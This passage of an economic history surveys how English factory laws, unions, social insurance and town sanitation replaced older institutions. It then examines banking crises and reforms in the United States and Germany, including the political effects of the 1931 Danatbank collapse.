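Senior's prediction was wrong. Factory employment in cotton grew from 277,000 in 1847 to 452,000 in 1862, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. It is less clear whether the laws shortened hours. Schulze-Gaevernitz reports that the working week at one weaving mill in Hyde was 80 hours in 1814, 72 in 1832 and about 54 in 1890. Hours there were already falling before any inspector arrived, and slightly faster per year than afterwards. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, similarly argues that better machines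 and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour, and that the law sped up the decline. Enforcement was weak at first. England had no civil registration of births until 1837, so surgeons often had to guess a child's age from its height and teeth.

### Unions and social insurance

Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, after a campaign by the tailor Francis Place and the MP Joseph Hume. A wave of strikes followed, and employers persuaded Parliament to restore some penalties the next year. Unions were now legal, but judges could still punish much of what unions did. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union. An act of 1871 protected union funds, and in 1875 Parliament legalised peaceful picketing and stopped treating a worker's breach of contract as a crime.

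The last of these changes has the best evidence. Before it, employers prosecuted about 10,000 workers a year for offences such as leaving a job early. *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) found that after 1875 wages rose more in counties where prosecutions had been common. Unions were still small in 1888, with about 750,000 members, or roughly one worker in twenty.

A replacement for the workhouse took longer. Social investigators, trade unions and Liberal politicians pressed for state pensions, which began in 1909 and paid up to five shillings a week to poor people over 70. The National Insurance Act of 1911 gave most manual workers sick pay and a doctor's care, and provided unemployment benefit for about 2.25 million people in trades like shipbuilding and construction. Doctors and insurance companies fought the health scheme until they won concessions. The pension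 clearly worked, because once former paupers could claim it, almost no one over 70 still got poor relief at home.

### Did the old rules have to go?

Optimists can argue that the old rules blocked growth, so industry could not have developed without the losses. Research on guilds gives them some support. Ogilvie (2019), in *The European Guilds*, concludes that guilds mainly enriched their members by shutting out women, migrants and religious minorities, and that they often resisted inventions that threatened them. Epstein (1998) argued that guilds were also useful because they enforced training contracts and spread skills. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) presents a model in which guilds work better than training within the family, because apprentices can learn from unrelated masters, but an open market in training works better still.

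England was already close to such a market. Its guilds were weak by 1700, and *Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England* (Wallis 2008) shows that many apprentices left before their seven years were up. Ben Zeev, Mokyr and van der Beek (2017) found that the number of apprentices rose readily when demand for their skills grew. Apprenticeship helped train the mechanics who built the new machines. Cotton, the fastest-growing industry, had boomed for thirty years before the repeal of 1814, mostly beyond the statute's reach. The optimists have a better case in wool, where workers used old laws to obstruct machinery.

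Even there, they can justify only opening the trades to newcomers. Letting more people become weavers did not require Parliament to jail those who bargained over pay, or to send the unemployed to workhouses. Parliament could also have adopted reforms such as the minimum wage proposed in 1808 and again, by the mill owner John Fielden, in 1835. Some weavers might have lost their jobs as a result, especially with cheap competition abroad, but a minimum wage would also have discouraged others from entering a failing trade.

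### The five questions

| | Factory laws | Trade unions | Poor relief and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old job done? | Yes for hours and child labour, but these laws did not set wages. | In part. Strong unions won better pay and controlled entry to some trades. | Harshly after 1834, and much better from 1909. |
| For how many people? | Textile workers at first, and most factory workers by the 1870s. | About one worker in twenty in 1888. | Anyone destitute, then poor people over 70 and most manual workers. |
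| Who can hold the successor to account? | Parliament, which received the inspectors' reports. | Union members. | Ratepayers, who elected the guardians, and later national voters. |
| How long was the gap? | 19 years from 1814 to the first inspectors, 36 to a fixed working day. | 61 years from 1814 to the laws of 1875. | 77 years from 1834 to national insurance. |
| What was lost during it? | The health and schooling of many mill children. | Pay and independence, above all for handloom weavers. | Relief at home for some of the poor, and family life in the workhouse. |

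If a working lifetime was about forty years, inspectors arrived after half a working lifetime, secure unions after one and a half, and national insurance after nearly two. A handloom weaver who was 20 in 1806, when the trade still paid 20 shillings a week, was 47 when Parliament created the inspectors and would have been 89 when picketing became legal. The inspectors had no authority over work in his cottage.

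## Disease and local government in England's industrial towns

The bodies that ran England's industrial towns in 1780 suited places of a few thousand people, and they could not build the waterworks and sewers that a city needed. The factory inspectors of 1833 could limit a child's hours in the mill, but they had no power over drinking water or cesspits, and in most industrial towns nobody had much. Parliament replaced the old bodies in stages between 1835 and 1875 with elected councils, which eventually did the job better than anyone had before. In the meantime, life expectancy in the centres of the largest towns was only about 33 years.

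### Who ran a town in 1780

The parish vestry, a meeting of local taxpayers or a small committee of them, looked after poor relief and the roads. Many older towns also had a corporation, a council with a royal charter that managed the town's property and markets. Some corporations were closed, meaning their members chose their own successors and answered to no voters. Where nobody would pave or light the streets, leading residents could ask Parliament for a local act creating an improvement commission with the power to raise a tax for the work. Before Manchester got a corporation in 1838, a manorial court, parish officers and commissioners governed it.

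None of these bodies had a general duty to supply water or remove sewage. People in a small town could just about manage with wells, cesspits and carts that took waste to nearby farms. But Bradford grew from about 13,000 people in 1801 to about 104,000 in 1851, and at that size the cesspits leaked into the wells. Drains had to follow the slope of the land across parish boundaries, so one vestry could not build a useful system alone. A reservoir cost far more than a year's taxes, and a town that wanted to borrow for one usually needed its own act of Parliament.

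Private companies laid most of the early water pipes, as Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022) describe in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*. The companies had little reason to lay pipes in streets where people could not pay.

### Life expectancy in the large towns

The best-known estimates of how this affected health come from Szreter and Mooney's *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998). The table uses their figures from 1851 onwards and, for 1838–44, a recalculation from Davenport's *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (2020). The national figures are approximate.

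| Period | Seven large towns, average | Liverpool | Manchester | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1838–44 | 33 | 27 | 28 | 41 |
| 1851–60 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 41 |
| 1861–70 | 33 | 25 | 29 | 41 |
| 1871–80 | 35 | 28 | 32 | 43 |
| 1881–90 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 45 |
| 1891–1900 | 39 | 30 | 36 | 46 |

The town figures cover only the central districts. In the 1850s, people in the outer districts lived between three and eleven years longer.

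A life expectancy of 25 mainly reflects the deaths of children, not most adults dying at 25. At the rates Davenport gives for the 1860s, about 53 of every 100 babies born in central Liverpool would have reached age five, compared with about 83 in a rural district of Devon. The Liverpool figure may be slightly too low, because parents there failed to register many births.

Szreter and Mooney originally argued that life expectancy in the largest towns was much lower in the 1830s and 1840s, at 29 or 30, than in the decades that followed. They had no figures for large English towns in the 1830s, so they relied on burial records from Glasgow. For the 1840s they used official calculations that put life expectancy in both Liverpool and Manchester under 26. Davenport points out that Liverpool's calculation used deaths from a single year and that Manchester's left out the healthier edges of the district.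 With those problems corrected, the towns were about as deadly in 1840 as in 1860. Szreter and Mooney contested this, and Davenport answered them in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*.

Szreter blames the supposed crisis on politics, particularly on councils that refused to spend money. Davenport agrees that more young children died from the 1830s onwards, but finds the same rise in places with no industry. In the Devon parish of Morchard Bishop, 48 of every 1,000 one-year-olds died before the age of five in 1825–37. In the district around it, the figure a few years later was 86. Child deaths also rose in Stockholm, which was hardly growing. Scarlet fever is a likely cause, as it seems to have become more dangerous in the 1830s. It caused 13 to 15 per cent of deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales between 1851 and 1880, and under 4 per cent in the following decade.

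The old system had never kept towns healthy either. From 1675 to 1749, 209 to 270 of every 1,000 babies in four small market towns died in their first year, roughly the same rate as in Liverpool and Manchester in the 1840s. Towns became much safer between about 1750 and 1820, partly because of smallpox vaccination, but then the improvement stopped. The failure of local government is therefore better described as fifty years of lost progress than as a collapse from a healthier past.

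### New councils, boards and loans

The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 replaced the old corporations in 178 boroughs with councils elected by local taxpayers. Another 110 undemocratic corporations, in small market towns, survived until the 1880s, according to Rothwell's *The Impact of the 1883 Municipal Corporations Act*. The new councils at first had narrow powers, mainly over property, policing, lighting and markets.

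Edwin Chadwick, who helped design the harsh Poor Law of 1834, published a report on the living conditions of labourers in 1842. He wrongly believed that the smell of rotting waste caused disease, but this belief led him to recommend drains and clean water. The Public Health Act of 1848 created a General Board of Health in London and allowed towns to set up local boards. According to Fee and Brown's *The Public Health Act of 1848*, the General Board could create a local board if a tenth of the taxpayers petitioned for it, or impose one if the death rate had averaged more than 23 per 1,000 over seven years. The General Board rarely used its power to impose them.

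A council that adopted the act could borrow up to the yearly taxable value of the property in the town and repay the money over 30 years (Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, 2008, *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*). In 1858 Parliament made it harder to set up a board by requiring the approval of a taxpayers' meeting. But after the cholera epidemic of 1866, it passed a series of acts, ending with the Public Health Act of 1875, that obliged towns to provide clean water and dispose of sewage, and offered them cheap loans to do so.

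Liverpool, Salford, Manchester and Leeds took over their water supplies early, between 1848 and 1852. In the 1850s Manchester built reservoirs in the Pennines to bring in clean water, and by the 1890s it was piping water from the Lake District, more than 90 miles away. Birmingham bought out its private water company only in 1876, and Sheffield in 1887.

Sewers took longer. Privies stored months of waste near houses, and many councils began by replacing them with pails that workmen emptied regularly. Flush toilets spread slowly and were still not universal in 1911. For decades the new sewers mostly carried untreated waste into the nearest river, creating a problem for the towns downstream.

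### How many deaths the works prevented

Deaths in the towns fell from the 1870s, as spending on sanitary works rose. But deaths also fell in villages that had no sewers, and scarlet fever was becoming less deadly at the same time. To separate these causes, economists compare towns that invested heavily with towns that invested little. Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancy in the 1860s. By the 1890s, people in Hull lived three years longer than people in Sunderland, and Hull was spending about twice as much per head on sanitary works.

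In *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900*, Chapman (2018) extended this comparison to most of urban England and Wales. He measured investment by the debts of about 900 town authorities and followed deaths in the districts around them over four decades. He compared each district with itself in other decades, allowed for changes common to all districts, and estimated that investment explains about 30 per cent of the fall in the death rate.

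That estimate may be too low, because towns often built sewers when they expected more disease, which would hide part of the benefit. Chapman used each district's borrowing in the previous decade to predict its current investment, and the estimate rose to as much as 60 per cent. This method works only if past borrowing affected later deaths solely through current investment, and Chapman acknowledges several reasons to doubt that. He also ran useful checks and found no link between investment and deaths from childbirth or violence, or deaths in the rural parts of the same districts.

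Aidt, Davenport and Gray find a much smaller figure for 1880 to 1909. They studied the 16 largest towns outside London, using weekly death counts for exactly the area each council governed, and separated spending on water from spending on sewers. In the 11 towns with public waterworks, sewers explain about 13 per cent of the fall in deaths, and sewers and water together explain about 17 per cent. Sewers seem to have helped only where a town had also invested enough in water, perhaps because flush toilets need a good indoor water supply.

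If the death rate in a town of 100,000 fell by 4 per 1,000, 400 fewer people would die each year. Sanitary works would account for 68 of that 400 on the lowest estimate, 120 on Chapman's simpler estimate and 240 on his highest.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the 1860s are included. When Aidt, Davenport and Gray applied Chapman's approach to their own 16 towns for 1871–1900, debt explained only about 10 per cent of the fall, too little to distinguish from chance. Adding the 1860s raised the figure to 35 per cent, but records of town debts begin only in 1867, so the numbers for that decade are unreliable. Chapman's measure also includes debts for gasworks and trams, and his sample has hundreds of smaller towns, many of which presumably built their waterworks later.

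But the 1860s may also matter because the earliest works saved the most lives. In Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester and Salford, where records of water loans go back further, investment in water explains about 39 per cent of the fall in infant deaths between 1845 and 1884, and much less afterwards. Four towns are a tiny sample, but the timing is medically plausible. Cholera, typhoid and dysentery spread mainly through water and kill many of the people they infect, so a town's first clean supply prevents a lot of deaths. The diarrhoea that killed infants spread more through dirty hands and flies, and remained common until after 1900.

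Aidt, Davenport and Gray find that sewers reduced total deaths but had no clear effect on deaths from diarrhoea or typhoid, the diseases one would expect them to prevent. They also discuss studies by other historians that found no obvious link between sanitary loans and deaths. The evidence is still good enough to say that the sanitary works saved lives. The 17 per cent figure is probably too low for the whole period because it leaves out the early waterworks, and Chapman's 60 per cent depends on an assumption that he himself doubts.

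### Why voters resisted

Elected councils took a long time to build waterworks that could save lives, mainly because of how they raised money. They paid for sanitation through the rates, a local property tax, and the voters were the people who paid it. A shopkeeper with a small house noticed every increase. Historians describe council politics as a struggle between "economists", who wanted low rates, and sanitary reformers, who often came from the richest families in town.

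Under the act of 1835, a man could vote if he had occupied a house or shop and paid rates on it for two and a half years. In the boroughs that Aidt, Daunton and Dutta studied, 29 per cent of men were on the register in 1852 and 64.5 per cent in 1884. In 1865 the share ranged from 11 to 82 per cent across towns. Many poor tenants paid their rates through the landlord, and some local officials refused to register them.

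Two studies have used this variation to test whether a wider vote led to more spending. Both conclude that it could reduce spending, but they disagree about whose votes were responsible. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta compared about 75 boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. Spending fell as the electorate widened until about 40 per cent of men could vote, then rose. They attribute the fall to lower-middle-class taxpayers, and argue that the small elites who ran the least democratic towns were more willing to pay.

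Chapman's *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* found nearly the reverse in 150 towns between 1867 and 1900. Spending rose as the middle class gained the vote and peaked when about half of men had it. It then fell by up to 25 per cent of a typical town's spending as poorer men joined the electorate. Chapman reran the earlier analysis and attributes the difference to his larger dataset.

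Chapman's account is more convincing because he has annual figures for twice as many towns as Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, and a second test supports it. Between 1869 and 1878, national reforms raised the share of poor voters in some towns but not in others, and spending then grew more slowly where the share had risen. Chapman's *Democratic reform and opposition to government expenditure* (2018) reports a similar effect from an 1894 reform that gave each household one vote and made the ballot secret. Neither he nor Aidt, Daunton and Dutta can explain the inaction of the 1840s, because their figures start a generation later.

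Poor voters who spent nearly all their income on food and rent might reasonably have preferred a little more bread now to a sewer that the town would be paying off for thirty years. Chapman's *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* finds that high borrowing costs also held back towns' investment, and that when loans became cheaper after 1887, councils invested more and fewer infants died.

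Extending the vote slowed the growth of spending but did not stop it. By then Parliament had taken part of the decision away from local voters, because the act of 1875 applied with or without their consent.

### The five questions

The start of the gap is again a matter of judgement. Life expectancy stopped improving around 1820 and began its long rise in the 1870s. Measured from 1820 to the act of 1875, the gap lasted 55 years, or about two generations.

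Slow government does not explain all the early deaths in those years. Crowding would have spread measles and scarlet fever under any council, and English cities had few examples to copy because they were among the first in the world to install modern sewers and piped water. The fairest way to judge the slower towns is to compare them with the quickest English ones. Manchester was bringing in clean water from the hills about twenty years before the law required every town to provide it, and people in the slower towns died because they had no similar supply.

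| | Clean water | Sewers and waste removal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old job done? | Yes, and far better than wells had done it. | In part. Some homes still had no flush toilet in 1911. |
| For how many people? | Most people in the large towns by the 1880s, though many had to fetch it from a shared tap. | A growing share of households. Nobody kept a reliable count. |
| Who can hold the successor to account? | Local voters, except in places like Bristol and Newcastle, where private companies still owned the waterworks in 1911. | Local voters, who often wanted lower rates, and Parliament. |
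| How long was the gap? | About 30 years from 1820 to the first large public schemes, 55 to a duty on every town. | 55 years to the legal duty, and decades more to finish the work. |
| What was lost during it? | Many lives, mainly those of infants and young children. | More lives, though researchers have not identified which diseases the sewers prevented. |

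## Banking crises in the United States and Germany, and financial crises since 1870

Governments have sometimes repaired a broken banking system within a year or two, whereas English towns took two generations to get proper sewers. The worst bank panic in the United States came in March 1933, and deposit insurance was in force ten months later. The German government merged the country's two largest failed banks about a year after they collapsed in July 1931. But a financial crisis can damage other institutions more than it damages banks. By the time of the merger, the Nazis were becoming the largest party in the German parliament.

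### Perez's theory of technology and crashes

Most banking crises do not begin with a new technology, but the economist Carlota Perez argues that some of the largest do. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, about one every fifty years, and finds the same stages in each:

1. Investors put money into a promising new industry, such as railways, and the first profits attract speculators.
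2. Speculation pushes share prices far above anything the firms could earn, though it also pays for tracks, factories or cables that people will use later.
3. Prices crash. Financiers lose their prestige, and governments find the public support to regulate them.
4. New institutions spread the benefits of the technology more widely, and a long period of steadier growth follows.

Her clearest example is mass production. Cars, oil and assembly lines fed the boom of the 1920s, and Wall Street crashed in 1929. The New Deal and the post-war welfare states then gave ordinary families enough income and security to buy what the factories made. For computers, she first dated the crash to 2000, when internet shares collapsed. In a 2009 article she treated the crisis of 2008 as the second half of the same episode.

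Perez argues that breakdown is a normal step towards better institutions, which, if true, would greatly strengthen the case for welcoming it. But her dates are so flexible that, with only five cases, it is hard to imagine a history that would have proved her wrong. She allows two years for the turn from crash to recovery in the 1890s, and fourteen in the United States after 1929.

Her scheme also leaves out many crises. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) lists 103 systemic banking crises in 20 advanced economies since 1870. Perez places three crashes in that period. Even if each had hit all 20 countries, they would account for only 60 of the crises. Perez never set out to explain every panic, but these figures mean that we can learn little about new technology from most of them.

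The biggest problem is with the fourth stage. The 1930s produced the New Deal in the United States and a dictatorship in Germany, and both countries went on to mass-produce goods. Perez accepts that fascist, Soviet and democratic governments all found ways to run a mass-production economy. Her theory therefore predicts that some new arrangement will follow a crash, but not that it will be a good one.

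Neither the panic of 1907 nor the German crash of 1931 was a technological shock. The first began with speculation in copper shares, and the second with foreign debts and a textile company's bad bets. Cars and radio did contribute to the American boom of the 1920s. New technology played its clearest role in 2023, when customers with smartphones withdrew their money from a Californian bank faster than in any earlier run on a large bank.

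### How a sound bank can fail

A small hypothetical bank illustrates what the reforms were meant to prevent. A hundred people have each deposited $1,000, and its owners have put in $10,000. The bank keeps $10,000 in cash and has lent out the other $100,000. The loans are good, but the borrowers will repay them over several years, and selling them this week would raise only $60,000.

The bank can pay ten depositors who ask for their money, but if all 100 ask, it can raise only $70,000, which pays the first 70 in the queue and leaves the last 30 with nothing. Even a depositor who trusts the bank should join the queue if they expect others to panic. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in 1983.

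A *lender of last resort*, usually a central bank, can stop the run by lending the bank $90,000 against its loans. With that money and its own cash, the bank can pay all hundred depositors, and it repays the central bank as its borrowers repay their loans. This works only if the bank's loans are good. If $15,000 of them are worthless, the bank has $95,000 to cover $100,000 of deposits, and somebody has to lose $5,000.

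### The panic of 1907 and the Federal Reserve

The United States had no central bank in 1907, because the charter of the last one had lapsed in 1836. In the big cities, banks belonged to clearing houses, private associations that settled payments between members and lent to those in trouble. New York's trust companies took deposits much as banks did, but kept less cash and mostly stayed outside the clearing house.

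That October, speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors learned that the president of the Knickerbocker Trust, one of the city's largest trust companies, had links to the speculators. On 22 October they withdrew about $8 million in three hours, and the Knickerbocker closed. J. P. Morgan, a 70-year-old financier who held no public office, spent the following weeks pressing other bankers to lend to the firms he judged sound. Banks across the country limited cash withdrawals.

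Congress passed a stopgap law in May 1908 that let groups of banks issue emergency currency, and it appointed a commission to design something permanent. The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 created twelve regional reserve banks, which could lend to their members against good loans, and a board in Washington to oversee them. The reserve banks opened in November 1914, seven years after the panic of 1907.

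Those seven years overstate the gap, because the stopgap law took only seven months and worked in the only serious test it faced. When war broke out in Europe in August 1914, savers and foreign investors panicked. American banks used the law to issue nearly $400 million in emergency currency, and very few banks failed.

### The Federal Reserve's failure, 1930–1933

The permanent institution, the Federal Reserve, did much worse. About 9,000 American banks closed between 1930 and 1933. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz showed in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the money supply shrank by about a third, and they blamed the Federal Reserve for letting it happen.

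Some of the Federal Reserve's failure came from its design. Roughly two thirds of American banks, most of them small, had not joined the system and could not borrow from it directly. The regional reserve banks disagreed about what to do, and nobody could easily overrule them. Officials also worried about losing gold, and in October 1931 they raised interest rates in the middle of the slump. Many believed that lending freely would only keep bad banks open.

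The border between two Federal Reserve districts, which ran through the middle of Mississippi, provides a natural experiment on that last belief. The reserve bank in Atlanta, which served the southern half of the state, lent readily to banks facing runs, while the one in St Louis, which served the northern half, held back. Gary Richardson and William Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, found that banks in the Atlanta half survived the panic of late 1930 at a higher rate, and that local trade held up better. Mississippi was a poor farming state, so the effect may have been larger or smaller in Chicago or New York. Still, the result suggests that the Federal Reserve could have reduced bank failures by lending to banks facing runs, but mostly did not.

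Friedman and Schwartz add that the Federal Reserve's existence may have made the 1930 banking crisis worse. Before 1914, clearing houses responded to panics by making banks restrict withdrawals early, which inconvenienced customers but kept many banks from failing. In 1930 the clearing houses left the problem to the Federal Reserve. A new institution can do harm if people trust it enough to abandon an older protection.

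### Deposit insurance and the securities laws

President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States on 6 March 1933, two days after taking office. Inspectors let sound banks reopen from the following week, and Congress gave the Federal Reserve wide powers to supply them with cash. By the end of the month, people had put back about two thirds of the money they had withdrawn during the panic.

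Deposit insurance came later, when the Banking Act of June 1933 created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which began insuring deposits of up to $2,500 in January 1934. If all the invented bank's depositors are insured, they have no reason to queue, because the last person in line is as safe as the first. As long as the bank is sound, the guarantee costs the insurer nothing. If $15,000 of its loans are worthless, the owners lose their $10,000 and the insurer covers the other $5,000.

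Only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Insurance was not the only reason, because the panic had ended before it took effect and the weakest banks had already closed. But around 600 banks a year had failed even in the prosperous 1920s, and failures stayed far below that level for four decades after 1934. This is good evidence that insurance and better inspection reduced bank failures, as Congress had hoped.

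Branch banking was an alternative to deposit insurance. Canada had no deposit insurance until 1967, yet none of its banks failed in the Depression. It had a few large banks with branches across the country, so a bad harvest in one province could not ruin them. Many American states banned or restricted branches to protect small local banks, and those banks' representatives in Congress pushed hard for deposit insurance, which allowed the banks to stay small. Roosevelt had doubts about deposit insurance because he feared it would reward careless bankers.

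He had reason to worry. Eight states had set up deposit insurance schemes between 1908 and 1917, and all eight collapsed in the 1920s. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski found in *Stealing Deposits* (2019) that the insured banks in those states attracted deposits from uninsured rivals and took more risks with them. The same thing happened nationally in the 1980s, when savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, gambled with insured deposits. Their failures cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

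The securities laws work at an earlier stage. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new shares or bonds to the public to disclose their finances, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce the rules. Disclosure makes it harder to hide the kind of losses that start a panic, though it cannot stop a bank run already under way. The 1934 act also let the Federal Reserve limit how much people could borrow to buy shares.

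The evidence on these laws is mixed. George Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared new share issues before and after the laws and found little improvement in the average investor's returns. Carol Simon (1989) found that returns improved on new issues outside the New York Stock Exchange, where buyers had known least. Both found that returns became less erratic. That could mean disclosure exposed the worst gambles, or that risky companies stopped selling shares to the public.

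### The collapse of Danatbank

Germany's industrial output fell by 40 per cent in the Depression, and among the major industrial countries only the United States had a comparable slump. German banks had little capital and owed a lot of money to foreigners, who could withdraw it at short notice. In May 1931 the failure of a large Austrian bank, the Creditanstalt, made those foreigners nervous. In the same month Danatbank, the second largest bank in Germany, learned that the textile firm Nordwolle had been hiding enormous losses. Danatbank had lent Nordwolle a sum equal to 80 per cent of the bank's capital.

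The German central bank could do little to help, because it was running out of reserves and had promised to exchange marks for gold. A dispute with France over a planned customs union with Austria ended any hope of foreign loans. Danatbank failed in July, depositors ran on other banks, and Dresdner Bank failed too. The government temporarily shut the banks and in effect took Germany off the gold standard.

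Danatbank did business all over Germany, but not in every city, so places that depended on it can be compared with places that did not. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, did this for 209 cities. In 46 per cent of them, the bank had a branch or local companies relied on it heavily. These cities tended to be bigger than the others, but before the crisis they had similar incomes and unemployment, and their support for the Nazis had not been growing any faster.

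Average city income fell by about 14 per cent between 1928 and 1934, and by a further 7.8 percentage points where Danatbank was present. Companies that banked with it cut their total pay by over 20 percentage points more than other companies, although only 27 such companies reported the figures. The Nazi vote share rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city between September 1930 and July 1932, and by another 2.9 points where Danatbank was present.

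Lost income explains little of the extra vote. Dresdner Bank's failure hurt local incomes just as badly, but the Nazis gained no extra votes from it. Doerr and colleagues think the difference was Danatbank's manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, who was Jewish. Nazi newspapers blamed him personally for the disaster, and the mainstream press wrote about him far more than about the heads of other banks. Danatbank's presence added 6.0 points to the Nazi gain in cities where anti-Semitic parties had won votes before the First World War, and 1.9 points elsewhere. The first group contains only 44 cities, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the pattern is similar when cities are compared by their history of medieval and later pogroms. After 1933, cities where Danatbank had been present also persecuted Jews somewhat more.

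These local effects are too small to explain Hitler's success. Fewer than half the cities had links to Danatbank, so an extra 2.9 points in those cities comes to about 1.3 points across all cities, out of a total gain of 17.2. The crisis may also have won the Nazis votes everywhere, as their main newspaper boasted in 1932, but comparing cities cannot measure an effect they all shared.

### Austerity and other explanations of the Nazi rise

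Chancellor Heinrich Brüning raised taxes and cut spending by emergency decree from July 1930. Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues studied spending in 98 cities and taxes in 1,024 districts over four elections in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021). Where austerity was one standard deviation harsher, the Nazi vote was a quarter to half a standard deviation higher. The pattern also held between neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which presumably had similar economies but different budgets. In cities that cut health spending more, deaths rose more and the Nazis gained more votes.

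The banking crisis and austerity are compatible explanations, and each probably made the other worse. Doerr and colleagues compare cities within the same state or province, so differences in austerity between states cannot explain their result. Cuts by individual cities might explain it, since a city whose companies had lost their bank would also have collected less tax.

Neither explanation accounts for the Nazis' first big success. Their vote jumped from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 18.3 per cent in September 1930, ten months before Danatbank failed and only two months after the first austerity decree. The Depression was already under way by then, but unemployment is a weaker explanation than it seems, because people who lost their jobs were more likely to vote Communist. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues also note that other countries, including the United States, had very high unemployment without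 a similar turn to extremists. Resentment of the Versailles treaty was already widespread in 1928, so it doesn't easily explain the jump either.

Hitler needed the support of conservative politicians as well as votes to become chancellor. The Nazi share of the vote fell from 37 per cent in July 1932 to 33 per cent in November, as the economy began to improve and a new government eased austerity. President Paul von Hindenburg still appointed Hitler in January 1933, after conservative politicians assured him that they could keep the Nazis under control.

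The banks recovered much sooner than the country. The state at first owned 75 per cent of the merged Danatbank and Dresdner Bank, and a law of December 1934 put all banks under permanent supervision. West Germany kept that law, with changes, until 1961. A murderous dictatorship therefore produced a lasting banking reform, and the aftermath of 1931 would look like a success if judged by the banks alone.

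### Votes after financial crises since 1870

Far-right parties commonly gain votes after financial crises, and Germany was an extreme case. Funke and colleagues collected the results of 827 national elections in 20 countries between 1870 and 2014, but their figures on extreme parties start in 1919 because earlier parties were too hard to classify. Far-right parties won about 6 per cent of the vote on average in the five years before a financial crisis and about 10 per cent in the five years after it. After allowing for economic growth and inflation, they estimate that the far-right vote rises by about 30 per cent, which would take a party from 10 per cent of the vote to 13. The far left made no similar gain.

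The result holds when the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis are excluded, but it depends somewhat on which parties count as extreme. The far-right list includes milder populists such as the UK Independence Party, and the far-left list includes Italy's Five Star Movement. Between the wars, Germany and Italy account for a good part of the increase.

Governing also becomes harder. After crises since 1950, the parties in government won about 4.4 percentage points less of the vote, and one more party than usual entered parliament. Neither change was clear before the Second World War. Strikes, riots and demonstrations more than doubled, from about 1.2 to nearly 3 a year per country.

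Ordinary recessions had little effect on any of this, and even very deep recessions had much less effect without a banking crisis. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *The political aftermath of financial crises*, suggest that voters blame someone for a banking crisis and resent paying to rescue banks. The Danatbank case, with its convenient scapegoat, fits that idea. But Good Authority's *Why economic crises help right-wing parties* (2025) describes research by Yotam Margalit and Omer Solodoch, covering 24 countries over half a century, which finds that economic crises in general tend to favour the right. They looked at the right as a whole, not just its extremes, so both findings could be true.

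Most of these effects fade. The rise in the far-right vote peaks after about five years, and after eight it is too small to distinguish from zero. Only the number of parties in parliament stays higher. But the same three economists later wrote in *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists* that the populist surge after 2008 had outlasted earlier ones. And even if politics returns to normal after ten years on average, it may not do so where an extreme party abolishes elections within the first two, as happened in Germany.

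### Whether crises make reform easier

Perez expects a crash to build support for reform. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, argue almost the opposite. Debtors most need relief in a crisis, when lenders can least afford to give it, so politics becomes more bitter just when compromise would be most useful.

Mian and colleagues compare up to five years on either side of each crisis, using data from 70 countries. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by over 6 points, from an average of 56 per cent, and the opposition's rose by 8. New governments were weaker too, so the change was more than voters punishing whoever was in charge. Surveys in 60 countries also show people moving towards the political extremes after most kinds of crisis. But Mian and colleagues call their evidence that these changes block financial reform "less clear-cut",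 and their estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a large effect or none.

The American reforms suggest how the two views might fit together. A crisis may make reform possible for a short time, with the outcome then depending on whether one party happens to have enough power to pass it. Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in 1913, deposit insurance in 1933 and, in 2010, its main response to the 2008 crash. In each of those years the Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. They lost the House of Representatives in November 2010, four months after the last of these laws passed.

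### Bank reform after 2008

The run of September 2008 happened mostly outside insured banks. The investment bank Lehman Brothers funded its holdings with short-term loans from other firms, which could refuse to renew them on any day. No insurance protected those lenders, just as the clearing house had not protected the Knickerbocker Trust. When Lehman failed, investors also withdrew money from money-market funds, which many savers had treated like bank accounts. The United States lost about 8.7 million jobs between early 2008 and early 2010.

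Reformers mainly wanted banks to hold more *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The invented bank has $10,000 of capital behind $100,000 of loans, or 10 per cent. Before the crisis, international rules required banks to hold common shares, the most dependable kind of capital, worth as little as 2 per cent of their assets, weighted for risk. A 3 per cent loss on those loans would ruin a bank with only $2,000 of capital. Basel III, an agreement that regulators from the main economies reached in 2010, raised the minimum to 4.5 per cent and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, for a total of $7,000 in this example. The largest banks have to hold more.

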